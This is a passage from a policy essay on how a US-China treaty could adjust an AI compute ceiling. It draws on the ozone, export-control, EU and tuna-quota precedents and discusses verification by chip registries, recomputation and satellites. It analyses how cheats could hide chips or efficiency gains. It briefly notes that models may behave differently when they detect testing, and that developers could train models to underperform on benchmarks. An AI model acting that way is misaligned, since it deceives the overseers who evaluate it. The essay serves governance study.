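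The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would be too slow for compute. Members must receive six months' notice before the meeting, and a change usually takes effect another six months later. The first set of changes took longer. Members agreed on it on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). If efficiency tripled each year, a compute ceiling calculated on the day of the proposal would permit three times the intended effective compute when it took effect twelve months later, and nine times the intended amount by the time the next year's ceiling replaced it. If efficiency grew 16-fold each year, the ceiling would permit 16 times and then 256 times the intended amount. The parties would need to shorten the delays or set each ceiling using a forecast of efficiency.

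The *Montreal Protocol*'s treatment of developing countries is more tempting to copy. Article 5 allowed developing countries with low consumption, including China, to delay their cuts by ten years. The members kept adjusting these terms too, and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* records the changes made in 1997. A similar delay for AI would let China keep increasing its training runs while the United States stopped, which might make an agreement much easier for Beijing to accept.

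But developing countries used so little CFC in 1987 that delaying their limits did limited harm. In the catch-up model, China would start at 10^26 FLOP and double every year, so it would reach a fixed American limit of 10^27 after about three years. After ten exempt years, it could train with 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times that limit. The parties would have to tie the end of the exemption to the size of the gap, and they would then argue over how to measure it.

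### Computer exports: a limit that followed the market

In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which could use them to design weapons. The limit applied to a single machine's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Presidents raised it repeatedly as hardware improved. For civilian buyers in China, it was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 28,000 by August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002. Over eight years, the limit rose by an average of about 2.4x a year.

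Congress did not have to approve these changes, but a 1998 law required the president to justify each one. The justification had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the last increase and found that the president had not adequately addressed any of the three (*Export Controls*, 2002).

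An industry group had started the review with a letter in August 2001. Companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, so restricting them was pointless. The president's report named ten companies that would make these servers, but when GAO contacted them, it found that only Unisys was doing so by May 2002. Defense Department officials said that the new limit had been determined by the market and the government's view of what it could control, not by an assessment of which weapons programs would benefit. Yet 98% of the department's own military computing needs could be met by machines at or below the new limit. An Energy Department agency had also concluded in 2001 that machines above 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

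The State Department admitted some gaps in the justification but defended the increase, arguing that the old limit no longer worked because buyers could link smaller, unrestricted machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built linked systems of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. But a Defense Department analysis concluded that linked systems were less capable than one large computer. If the State Department was right, the government was raising a limit that had already failed. A compute ceiling could fail the same way if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites that inspectors didn't watch.

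By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The government still used it in 2002, and the commerce secretary told GAO that replacing it would require a change in the law. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had switched to a new unit, but that the latest justification again did not fully meet the legal requirements. A compute treaty should therefore make its definition of a FLOP as easy to amend as the ceiling.

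The required analysis had little effect because the president could raise the limit without it. A treaty could prevent an increase from taking effect until an independent body had published its assessment. That would at least stop the parties from raising the ceiling first and justifying it later, though a government could still appoint friendly assessors.

The United States also raised its limit without waiting for its allies. The 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls by consensus, had a common limit of 28,000 MTOPS. After the American increase, US companies could sell machines almost seven times as fast as that limit without a licence, while their competitors were still bound by it. The arrangement was voluntary, so the other members could not stop the United States, which had the most to sell.

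Little is known about whether foreign buyers complied with their licences. Licences often specified where a computer had to stay and how its owner could use it, and US officials were supposed to visit and check. In China, the government decided when visits took place, and more than 700 checks were outstanding in January 2002.

### The EU's unused power

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member governments can object. Under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version in force on 27 July 2026.

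Governments and experts have encouraged the Commission to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns about catastrophic risks, was among the experts who supported a revision and a way for companies to show that the threshold should not apply to their model. The Commission planned to brief member governments that September. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still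 not committed to a change by April, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold.

Delay by an expert administration is not surprising, since companies also want predictable rules. The direction of the change is odd, because algorithmic progress is usually an argument for lowering a compute ceiling, yet here governments cite technical progress as a reason to raise the threshold. Each argument makes sense for a different purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced models of the day has to rise as developers use more compute. The phrase "state of the art" points toward the second purpose, but the law's references to systemic risk fit the first at least as well.

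A treaty that only required an expert body to keep the ceiling "up to date" would invite the same confusion, and the leading power's companies would clearly favour one reading. The treaty would have to name the quantity to hold constant, such as effective compute relative to signing day.

The European case offers little evidence on compliance, because the rules for these models became enforceable only in August 2026.

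### Tuna: a formula that countries tested before adopting it

Japan, Australia and several other members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) catch this expensive fish under a shared annual quota. The commission had trouble agreeing on the total. According to CCSBT's specifications for its current formula, scientists were unsure how many fish there were, disagreed on how to find out, and had no agreed way to turn their advice into a quota. Estimates of algorithmic progress raise similar problems.

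The members moved forward without settling their disagreement about the fish. Scientists built a set of computer models that covered the plausible states of the stock and the fishery. They tested many candidate formulas in each model and looked for one that gave tolerable results whichever model was true. Members could see how each formula performed in the simulations before they committed to one.

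The resulting formula guided quotas from 2012 until a replacement took over in 2021. The current formula uses an estimate of young fish from genetic tagging, an estimate of adults from the family relationships among sampled fish, and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. Scientists feed these data into a fixed calculation every three years. They assess the stock separately, but the assessment does not enter the formula, so a dispute about the number of fish does not have to delay the quota. No change may be smaller than 100 tonnes or larger than 3,000.

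The resolution requires member states to use the formula to "guide" the quota (CCSBT, 2025), so they could reject the figure it recommends. In practice, they have followed it. CCSBT reports that the quota stayed at 17,647 tonnes for 2021 to 2023 and rose to 20,647 for the next three years. In 2026, members agreed on 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. Both increases were 3,000 tonnes, the maximum allowed.

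That decision also tested the escape clause, under which scientists check each year for "exceptional circumstances" that might make the formula's advice unsafe. In 2026, they found that the 2025 catch rate was high enough to qualify. According to CCSBT, they judged the risk to the stock to be low and left the recommendation unchanged. The scientists still had to exercise judgement, but on a much narrower question than what the quota should be.

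The spawning stock grew from about 5% of its original size in 2010 to 20% in 2020. CCSBT's 2026 estimate is 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%. Compliance has been imperfect. Indonesia had to give up 91.3 tonnes a year until 2026 to make up for an earlier overcatch, and the simulations allow for some illegal fishing. The record still compares favourably with that of yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean, where states negotiated a quota of 436,867 tonnes for 2027 and 2028, almost 4% above the 421,000 that scientists had recommended, according to the *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* by IPNLF, a group that campaigns for pole-and-line fishing.

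Negotiators could test compute rules in a similar way. Suppose one rule lowers the ceiling threefold every year, and another lowers it in proportion to the measured gain in efficiency, but never by more than fivefold a year. The table shows the effective compute each rule would permit after two years, relative to the level at signing, if the measurements are accurate.

| True yearly gain in efficiency | Always cut 3x | Follow the measurement, up to 5x |
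|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3x | 1 | 1 |
| 16x | 28 | 10 |

Neither rule works at 16x. A proper test would also include measurement errors, sudden inventions and hidden chips, but the exercise would still let both governments reject bad rules without first agreeing on how fast algorithms improve.

Agreeing on a rule might take too long, however. CCSBT began this work in 2002. Its scientists agreed on a formula in 2005, but that attempt failed, as *Salvaged pearls* (2008) recounts, and members did not adopt one until 2011. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would be almost 20,000 times higher after nine years.

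### Two rivals instead of many members

The tuna formula sets the total catch and leaves each country's share to a separate agreement, so members can support a higher quota without losing ground to one another. The most bitter disputes are over the shares. Indonesia sought a larger one in 2025 and fell short, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). A common run ceiling can't separate the total from the shares, because every time the parties move it, they also change when the trailing power will catch up. A stock ceiling with fixed national shares could separate them, but China would then have to accept its present disadvantage permanently.

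The number of members matters too. When almost every country belongs to an environmental treaty, a majority can form without any particular one of them. The ozone treaty requires a majority in each of two large groups, so a proposal can pass despite some dissenters in both. If each group had one member, the same rule would give both a veto. Adding other countries to a compute treaty would make votes possible, but an outvoted superpower could leave, and the remaining members would have few chips.

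The quantities these treaties measure also depend little on what members keep secret. A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is a physical property that scientists can estimate more accurately over time. But the compute needed for a dangerous model falls partly because of methods that the leading companies keep secret, so one of the parties may know more about the correct ceiling than the body that sets it.

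Mistakes in fisheries are easier to repair than mistakes under a compute ceiling. Indonesia can make up for overfishing by catching less in later years, but a country that trains a model far above the ceiling still has that model even if it trains smaller ones afterwards. Tuna stocks also change slowly enough for a cautious formula to keep up. The quota can now change by at most about 15% over three years, whereas a compute ceiling would have to fall 27-fold in that time to offset a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

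A single authority could change each of the American and European limits without negotiating with a rival, and most of the pressure came from companies and governments that wanted a higher number. A treaty would add a second government with a reason to resist increases, which is an advantage if the default is cautious. If the default leaves the ceiling unchanged, that government could just as easily veto every cut.

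The most workable rule would probably combine several of these procedures. The ceiling would fall on a published schedule, a formula tested in advance would correct the schedule within fixed bounds, and any increase would need the consent of both governments. The schedule would still be hard to agree on, because it determines how soon China catches up. The two governments might compromise on a ceiling that falls by a factor of 1.5 each year. In the catch-up model, China would reach parity in 2.1 years. But if efficiency tripled annually, permitted effective compute would double every year until both governments agreed to lower the ceiling faster.

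## Whether rivals could trust the evidence that moves the ceiling

Under any procedure for moving the ceiling, each of the two governments would have to believe that the other is obeying the current limit, that the efficiency index is right, and that researchers have really met a claimed safety milestone.

Compliance with the ceiling is easier to check than the efficiency index or a safety milestone. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and working chips draw power, give off heat and send data over cables, so inspectors can count them and measure their use. The efficiency index depends on the best existing methods, which a company may have kept secret, and meeting a milestone depends on whether people find the evidence of safety convincing.

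Koopmanschap and Barten sort the enforcement measures in eight proposals by purpose: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. All three concern hardware. A government that did all three perfectly would know how many FLOP its rival had used, but not how much capability the rival got per FLOP.

### Who gains from a false report

Suppose a laboratory at the ceiling discovers a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. If it reports the discovery, *A* doubles, the ceiling halves, and the laboratory can train no better models than before. If it keeps the method secret, it can legally use twice the effective compute that the parties meant to allow. Its government would also benefit, so it may prefer not to ask about such discoveries. Neutral testers can't detect the concealment, because they can measure only the methods they know about.

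A trailing power that is still below the ceiling would rather exaggerate efficiency gains, since a higher index lowers the ceiling toward the largest training run it can already manage. One of its companies could use 6 x 10^23 FLOP to train a model, report 2 x 10^23 and claim a threefold gain. An agency could expose this by repeating the run on metered chips. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would have metered the original run as well.

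Tests catch exaggerated gains more easily than hidden ones, so undetected errors will mostly make the index too low and the ceiling too high. A developer could add to this error by training its models to do badly on the benchmarks used to calculate the index.

With safety milestones, a country's incentives depend on whether it has spare chips. A country with spare chips can use a higher ceiling at once, so it gains from claiming that a milestone has been met. A country short of chips falls behind again when the ceiling rises, so it gains from disputing the claim, even if the evidence is good. A neutral test can settle the dispute if the parties agreed on the test and the pass mark in advance and both can run it. But if the milestone is a safety case, a government that opposes a higher ceiling can always ask for one more experiment. The request might even be reasonable, since models sometimes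 behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

| False report | Who gains | Could a neutral test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a better method | A developer at the ceiling | Not unless the method leaks or someone uses it at a monitored site |
| Exaggerating a better method | A trailing power below the ceiling | Yes, by repeating the run on metered chips |
| Claiming a milestone too early | A power with spare chips | Yes, if the parties fixed the test and pass mark in advance |
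| Denying that researchers met a milestone | A power short of chips | Yes, if the pass mark leaves no room for judgement |

### Counting and metering declared chips

Checks on hardware would start with a registry, in which an agency would record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. They think tracking would work today because chip production depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

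Older chips are harder to account for, as American export controls have shown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit trade, found evidence of far fewer chips when it searched Chinese government records and Asian customs data. On two of the three smuggling routes it identified, it documented 56 chips bought by universities and research institutions and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. At around $30,000 a chip, these together come to roughly 500 chips. C4ADS was tracing routes, not estimating a total, but the difference shows how little of the trade leaves a usable record. Allen, an export control specialist, told a US House committee that smugglers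 have also deceived inspectors who came to check on chips.

Under an agreement, the Chinese government would help find the chips, which would be an important change. But if it wanted to cheat, it could use existing smuggling networks.

Once the agency has located the chips, inspectors can visit them. Under MIRI's agreement, every cluster larger than sixteen H100s moves to a monitored site, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. If they can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch those chips off, and inspectors confirm they stay off. This needs no new technology, but it would idle a lot of useful hardware. Inspectors would learn little about algorithms unless the treaty also let them read the code.

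Better monitoring would let more of the chips keep working. Cameras, power meters and devices on network cables can help show whether a site is training a model or only running one. To check the work itself, MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes roughly this procedure:

1. Devices on the network cables record data going in and out of the servers.
2. The owner commits to a record of all the work, so that nobody can alter it later.
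3. Verifiers pick pieces of that record at random.
4. Several different kinds of computer, in a room with no outside connection, repeat those pieces of work.
5. Verifiers compare the results with the record and wipe the computers' memory.

The evidence could show which chip performed each pass through a model and when. Verifiers could then confirm, for example, that a site had run only approved models.

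Random sampling reduces how much work verifiers must check, but it becomes less effective as the ceiling falls. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents runs for a year, and its owner hides one illegal run of 10^24 FLOP among the legal work. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, that run is about 0.03% of the site's output. If every sample covers an equally small piece of work, verifiers need about 9,400 samples for a 95% chance of hitting the illegal run. If the ceiling is cut threefold each year, after two years an illegal run can be a ninth of the size, and verifiers need about 84,000 samples.

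More samples also mean more false alarms. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match, 84,000 samples would produce 84 false alarms. A reader of *A system overview* worried that AI inspectors would flag so many innocent cases that a cheat could persuade the verifiers to ignore the flags. Another reader asked whether the system would have to forbid training across several data centres, and the reply conceded that this was tricky.

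Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants were still deciding how to build small demonstrations, including which components to use for the network devices. They also found that the system might conflict with how the strictest security standard for AI companies treats encrypted network traffic. MIRI's alternative is zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents, but they are not yet mature enough to use.

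Of these checks, only recomputation could also help with the efficiency index. The computers in the sealed room need the code and data to repeat a piece of training, so an agency could use the same room to compare the new recipe with the best one from signing day and publish only the ratio. The rival would learn *A* without learning the method. However, only three of the eight proposals include rerunning declared work, and rerunning would cover only methods used at a declared site.

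### Looking for undeclared chips

Governments would also have to search for undeclared chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellites as an independent check, so that monitoring doesn't rely only on permits and company statements. Large sites are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or water chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

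A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Power records are also poor at revealing small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s do.

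These results assume nobody is trying to hide a site. A government could disguise the cooling or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They add that their limit of 10,000 for reliable detection comes from one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

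Whistleblowers and spies could find what satellites miss, and might also expose a secret algorithm. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a leak is more likely the more important a discovery is and the more people know about it. A covert data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, but a better training method may need only a few researchers. The interviews and whistleblower protections in MIRI's agreement might help more in an American company than in a Chinese military laboratory.

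Gaps in intelligence can also make it hard to use. A US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on advanced Nvidia chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a news report described in Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026). The government was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. In a treaty dispute, China could deny such a claim, and the United States might be unable to prove it without exposing its source.

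| Check | Readiness | What it reveals about algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Feasible now for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Nothing |
| On-site inspection | Available now | Little, unless inspectors may read the code |
| Monitoring inside data centres | One or two years away, by Plan A's estimate | Whether a site is training or running models |
| Recomputing samples | Small demonstrations still in planning | The method in use, if the rules allow its release |
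| Satellites and power records | Reliable above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides the site | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Available now, with unpredictable results | Possibly a secret method |

### How many chips could stay hidden

*Introducing Plan A* explains the estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

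Public evidence falls well short of that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15%. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Governments could do better because they can demand sales records and use spies.

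Smuggling is a more serious problem for the estimate. China now has about two million H100-equivalents, so a 1.5% error would be 30,000, but Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute alone spans a range of 1.3 million. If Beijing declared every chip it knew about, Washington would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration. Smuggling should matter less by the time of Plan A's deal, because China would have many more chips and the smuggled ones would be a smaller share.

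Plan A includes a branch in which China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research and development. That total is plausible if growth continues. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, which would turn 20 million into almost 230 million in three years. If China held 8% of the 200 million, as in Davidson's account of the scenario, 1.5% of its chips would be 240,000. The branch's figure is about twice what the 98.5% estimate would leave China, which is a sensible margin.

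At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 23 days. Yet in this branch, the hidden project seems to reach superintelligence only around 2044. A reader objected that in the scenario's version of an open race, developers get there in 2031, a year after the deal would have taken effect. They asked why the hidden project needed more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when it could read everyone else's published algorithms.

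The AI Futures Project answers that research depends heavily on compute, and the hidden project has only about 1/200 of the compute the world was using for AI research. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, the hidden project would need 200 years to match one year of open racing. If it grew with the square root of compute, the hidden project would need about fourteen years, close to the date in the scenario, and with the cube root, about six. These figures are rough, but they show that the estimate depends on how much compute speeds up research, which nobody knows well. Barnett's finding that many important innovations needed little compute is a reason to worry that the hidden project might need only six years.

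Hiding the project for that long would be difficult. Half a million H100s would draw about 500 megawatts. China could split them among 500 sites that each looked like an ordinary commercial building, but this would involve many more people and make it harder to use all the chips for one model. The AI Futures Project thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size even without better technology. It is more confident that improved lie detectors and monitoring would rule out covert projects by 2040. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%, but was considering a stricter deal that also dismantled the chip industry. The commenter also said most of the hidden chips would probably break after about five years.

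### Why a fixed hidden stock becomes more dangerous

Even if a cheat never obtained another chip, better algorithms would let it train stronger models on the chips it had. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed hidden stock would produce 27 times as much effective compute in its fourth year as in its first. Chip failures would slow this growth but probably not stop it. If a fifth of the stock failed every year, effective compute would still grow 2.4x a year. At that failure rate, it would shrink only if efficiency grew less than 1.25x a year.

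The same progress makes smaller sites dangerous. The table shows how many H100s a cheat would need to train, in one year, a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP at signing.

| Time since signing | Efficiency grows 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 21,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 years | 14,000 | 3,600 | 125 |
| 3 years | 9,500 | 1,200 | 8 |
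| 5 years | 4,200 | 130 | Less than one |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cluster would within slightly more than a year shrink below the size that satellites can reliably detect. After five years, it would fit in two shipping containers. The search would have to become about three times as sensitive every year just to rule out the same danger.

Algorithmic progress also changes how the parties should treat the chips they never found. A 1.5% gap might be acceptable at signing and intolerable five years later, even if no one has hidden more chips. Inspectors would have to keep searching, and the parties would need a way to reduce the legal limits if the search stalled. Slower algorithmic progress would give them more time, which is one reason Plan A is designed to get most improvement from larger training runs.

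A sudden discovery could make the problem worse than the table suggests. Some critics of Plan A fear that someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that it makes superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. A defender of the plan replied in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that new architectures needing far less compute than leading models have been rare, and that people have tried for years to copy the brain without success. That record makes such a discovery seem unlikely in any one year, but it is more likely over the decades that a treaty might have to last.

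### Publishing the research

Counting chips can't reveal an efficiency gain that a company keeps secret. Plan A's remedy is to publish almost everything, which *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls total research transparency. Companies would have to do their research in data centres that both governments monitor. Code, experiments and training runs would be open to the public almost immediately, but the finished models and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres. Anyone could buy compute there and run experiments on a model during its training.

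Under this system, a Chinese academic could test an American claim about efficiency without relying on an inspector. The public could also look for flaws in a safety case before governments raised the ceiling. Outside experts have far less access now. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, its questions had to be obviously connected to that risk, so it couldn't just ask companies to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers and could redact them. If everything were public, researchers wouldn't have to guess which facts would matter.

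Publication would also weaken the incentive to look for secret gains, because competitors would see a better method at once. But a company might still profit from being first. One of Plan A's contributors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

A company could also publish too little. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic imagines an Indian company whose paper describes a new training dataset too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. The company's model seems smarter to users but scores no better on standard benchmarks. By the time an overstretched American agency has raised the matter with Indian regulators, companies in other countries have copied the technique. An efficiency index based on benchmarks would miss this gain.

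Transparency might make some safety evidence worse. Companies could avoid experiments that might embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. The supplement calls this "safety theater". An agency could reduce the problem by choosing the experiments itself.

The supplement compares total transparency with two more secretive plans. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secure site, and auditors from both countries would approve what left it. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could send almost nothing out. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these figures very rough and would like security experts to replace them. Even under total transparency, not everything would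 spread, because large training datasets are harder to copy than ideas.

Auditors are the weak point of the filtered plan. Researchers can often memorise a new algorithm, so a Chinese auditor who learned enough to check an American efficiency claim could take the method back to China. Keeping auditors on site would prevent this, but the Chinese government would then have to trust a short verdict from people it couldn't question freely.

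Total transparency would require the leader to give up one of its main advantages. According to the supplement, better algorithms are AI companies' main protection from competitors, and the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably object. Friedman also predicts resistance in Washington. The United States would still have more chips, and its companies would keep some of their data.

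Immediate publication would help the trailing power catch up sooner. In the catch-up model, learning of new methods four to eight months late left it with 48% to 69% of the leader's effective compute when both trained at the ceiling. Publication would remove much of that disadvantage. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples each year, and the trailing power makes no discoveries of its own but receives the share of the leader's discoveries that the supplement estimates under each policy. If both start with equal methods, after three years the leader would be about 3 times as efficient under total transparency, 6 times under filtered transparency and 17 times under algorithmic security. The real differences would be smaller, because Chinese companies also make discoveries.

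A covert project would also get the published methods, which would make its fixed stock of chips more dangerous. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it considers bad regulation a bigger risk than covert projects. That judgement is easier to defend if inspectors can find 98.5% of the chips. If they miss 5%, or if efficiency rises much faster than 3x a year, publishing every method could help a covert project more than it helps the regulators.
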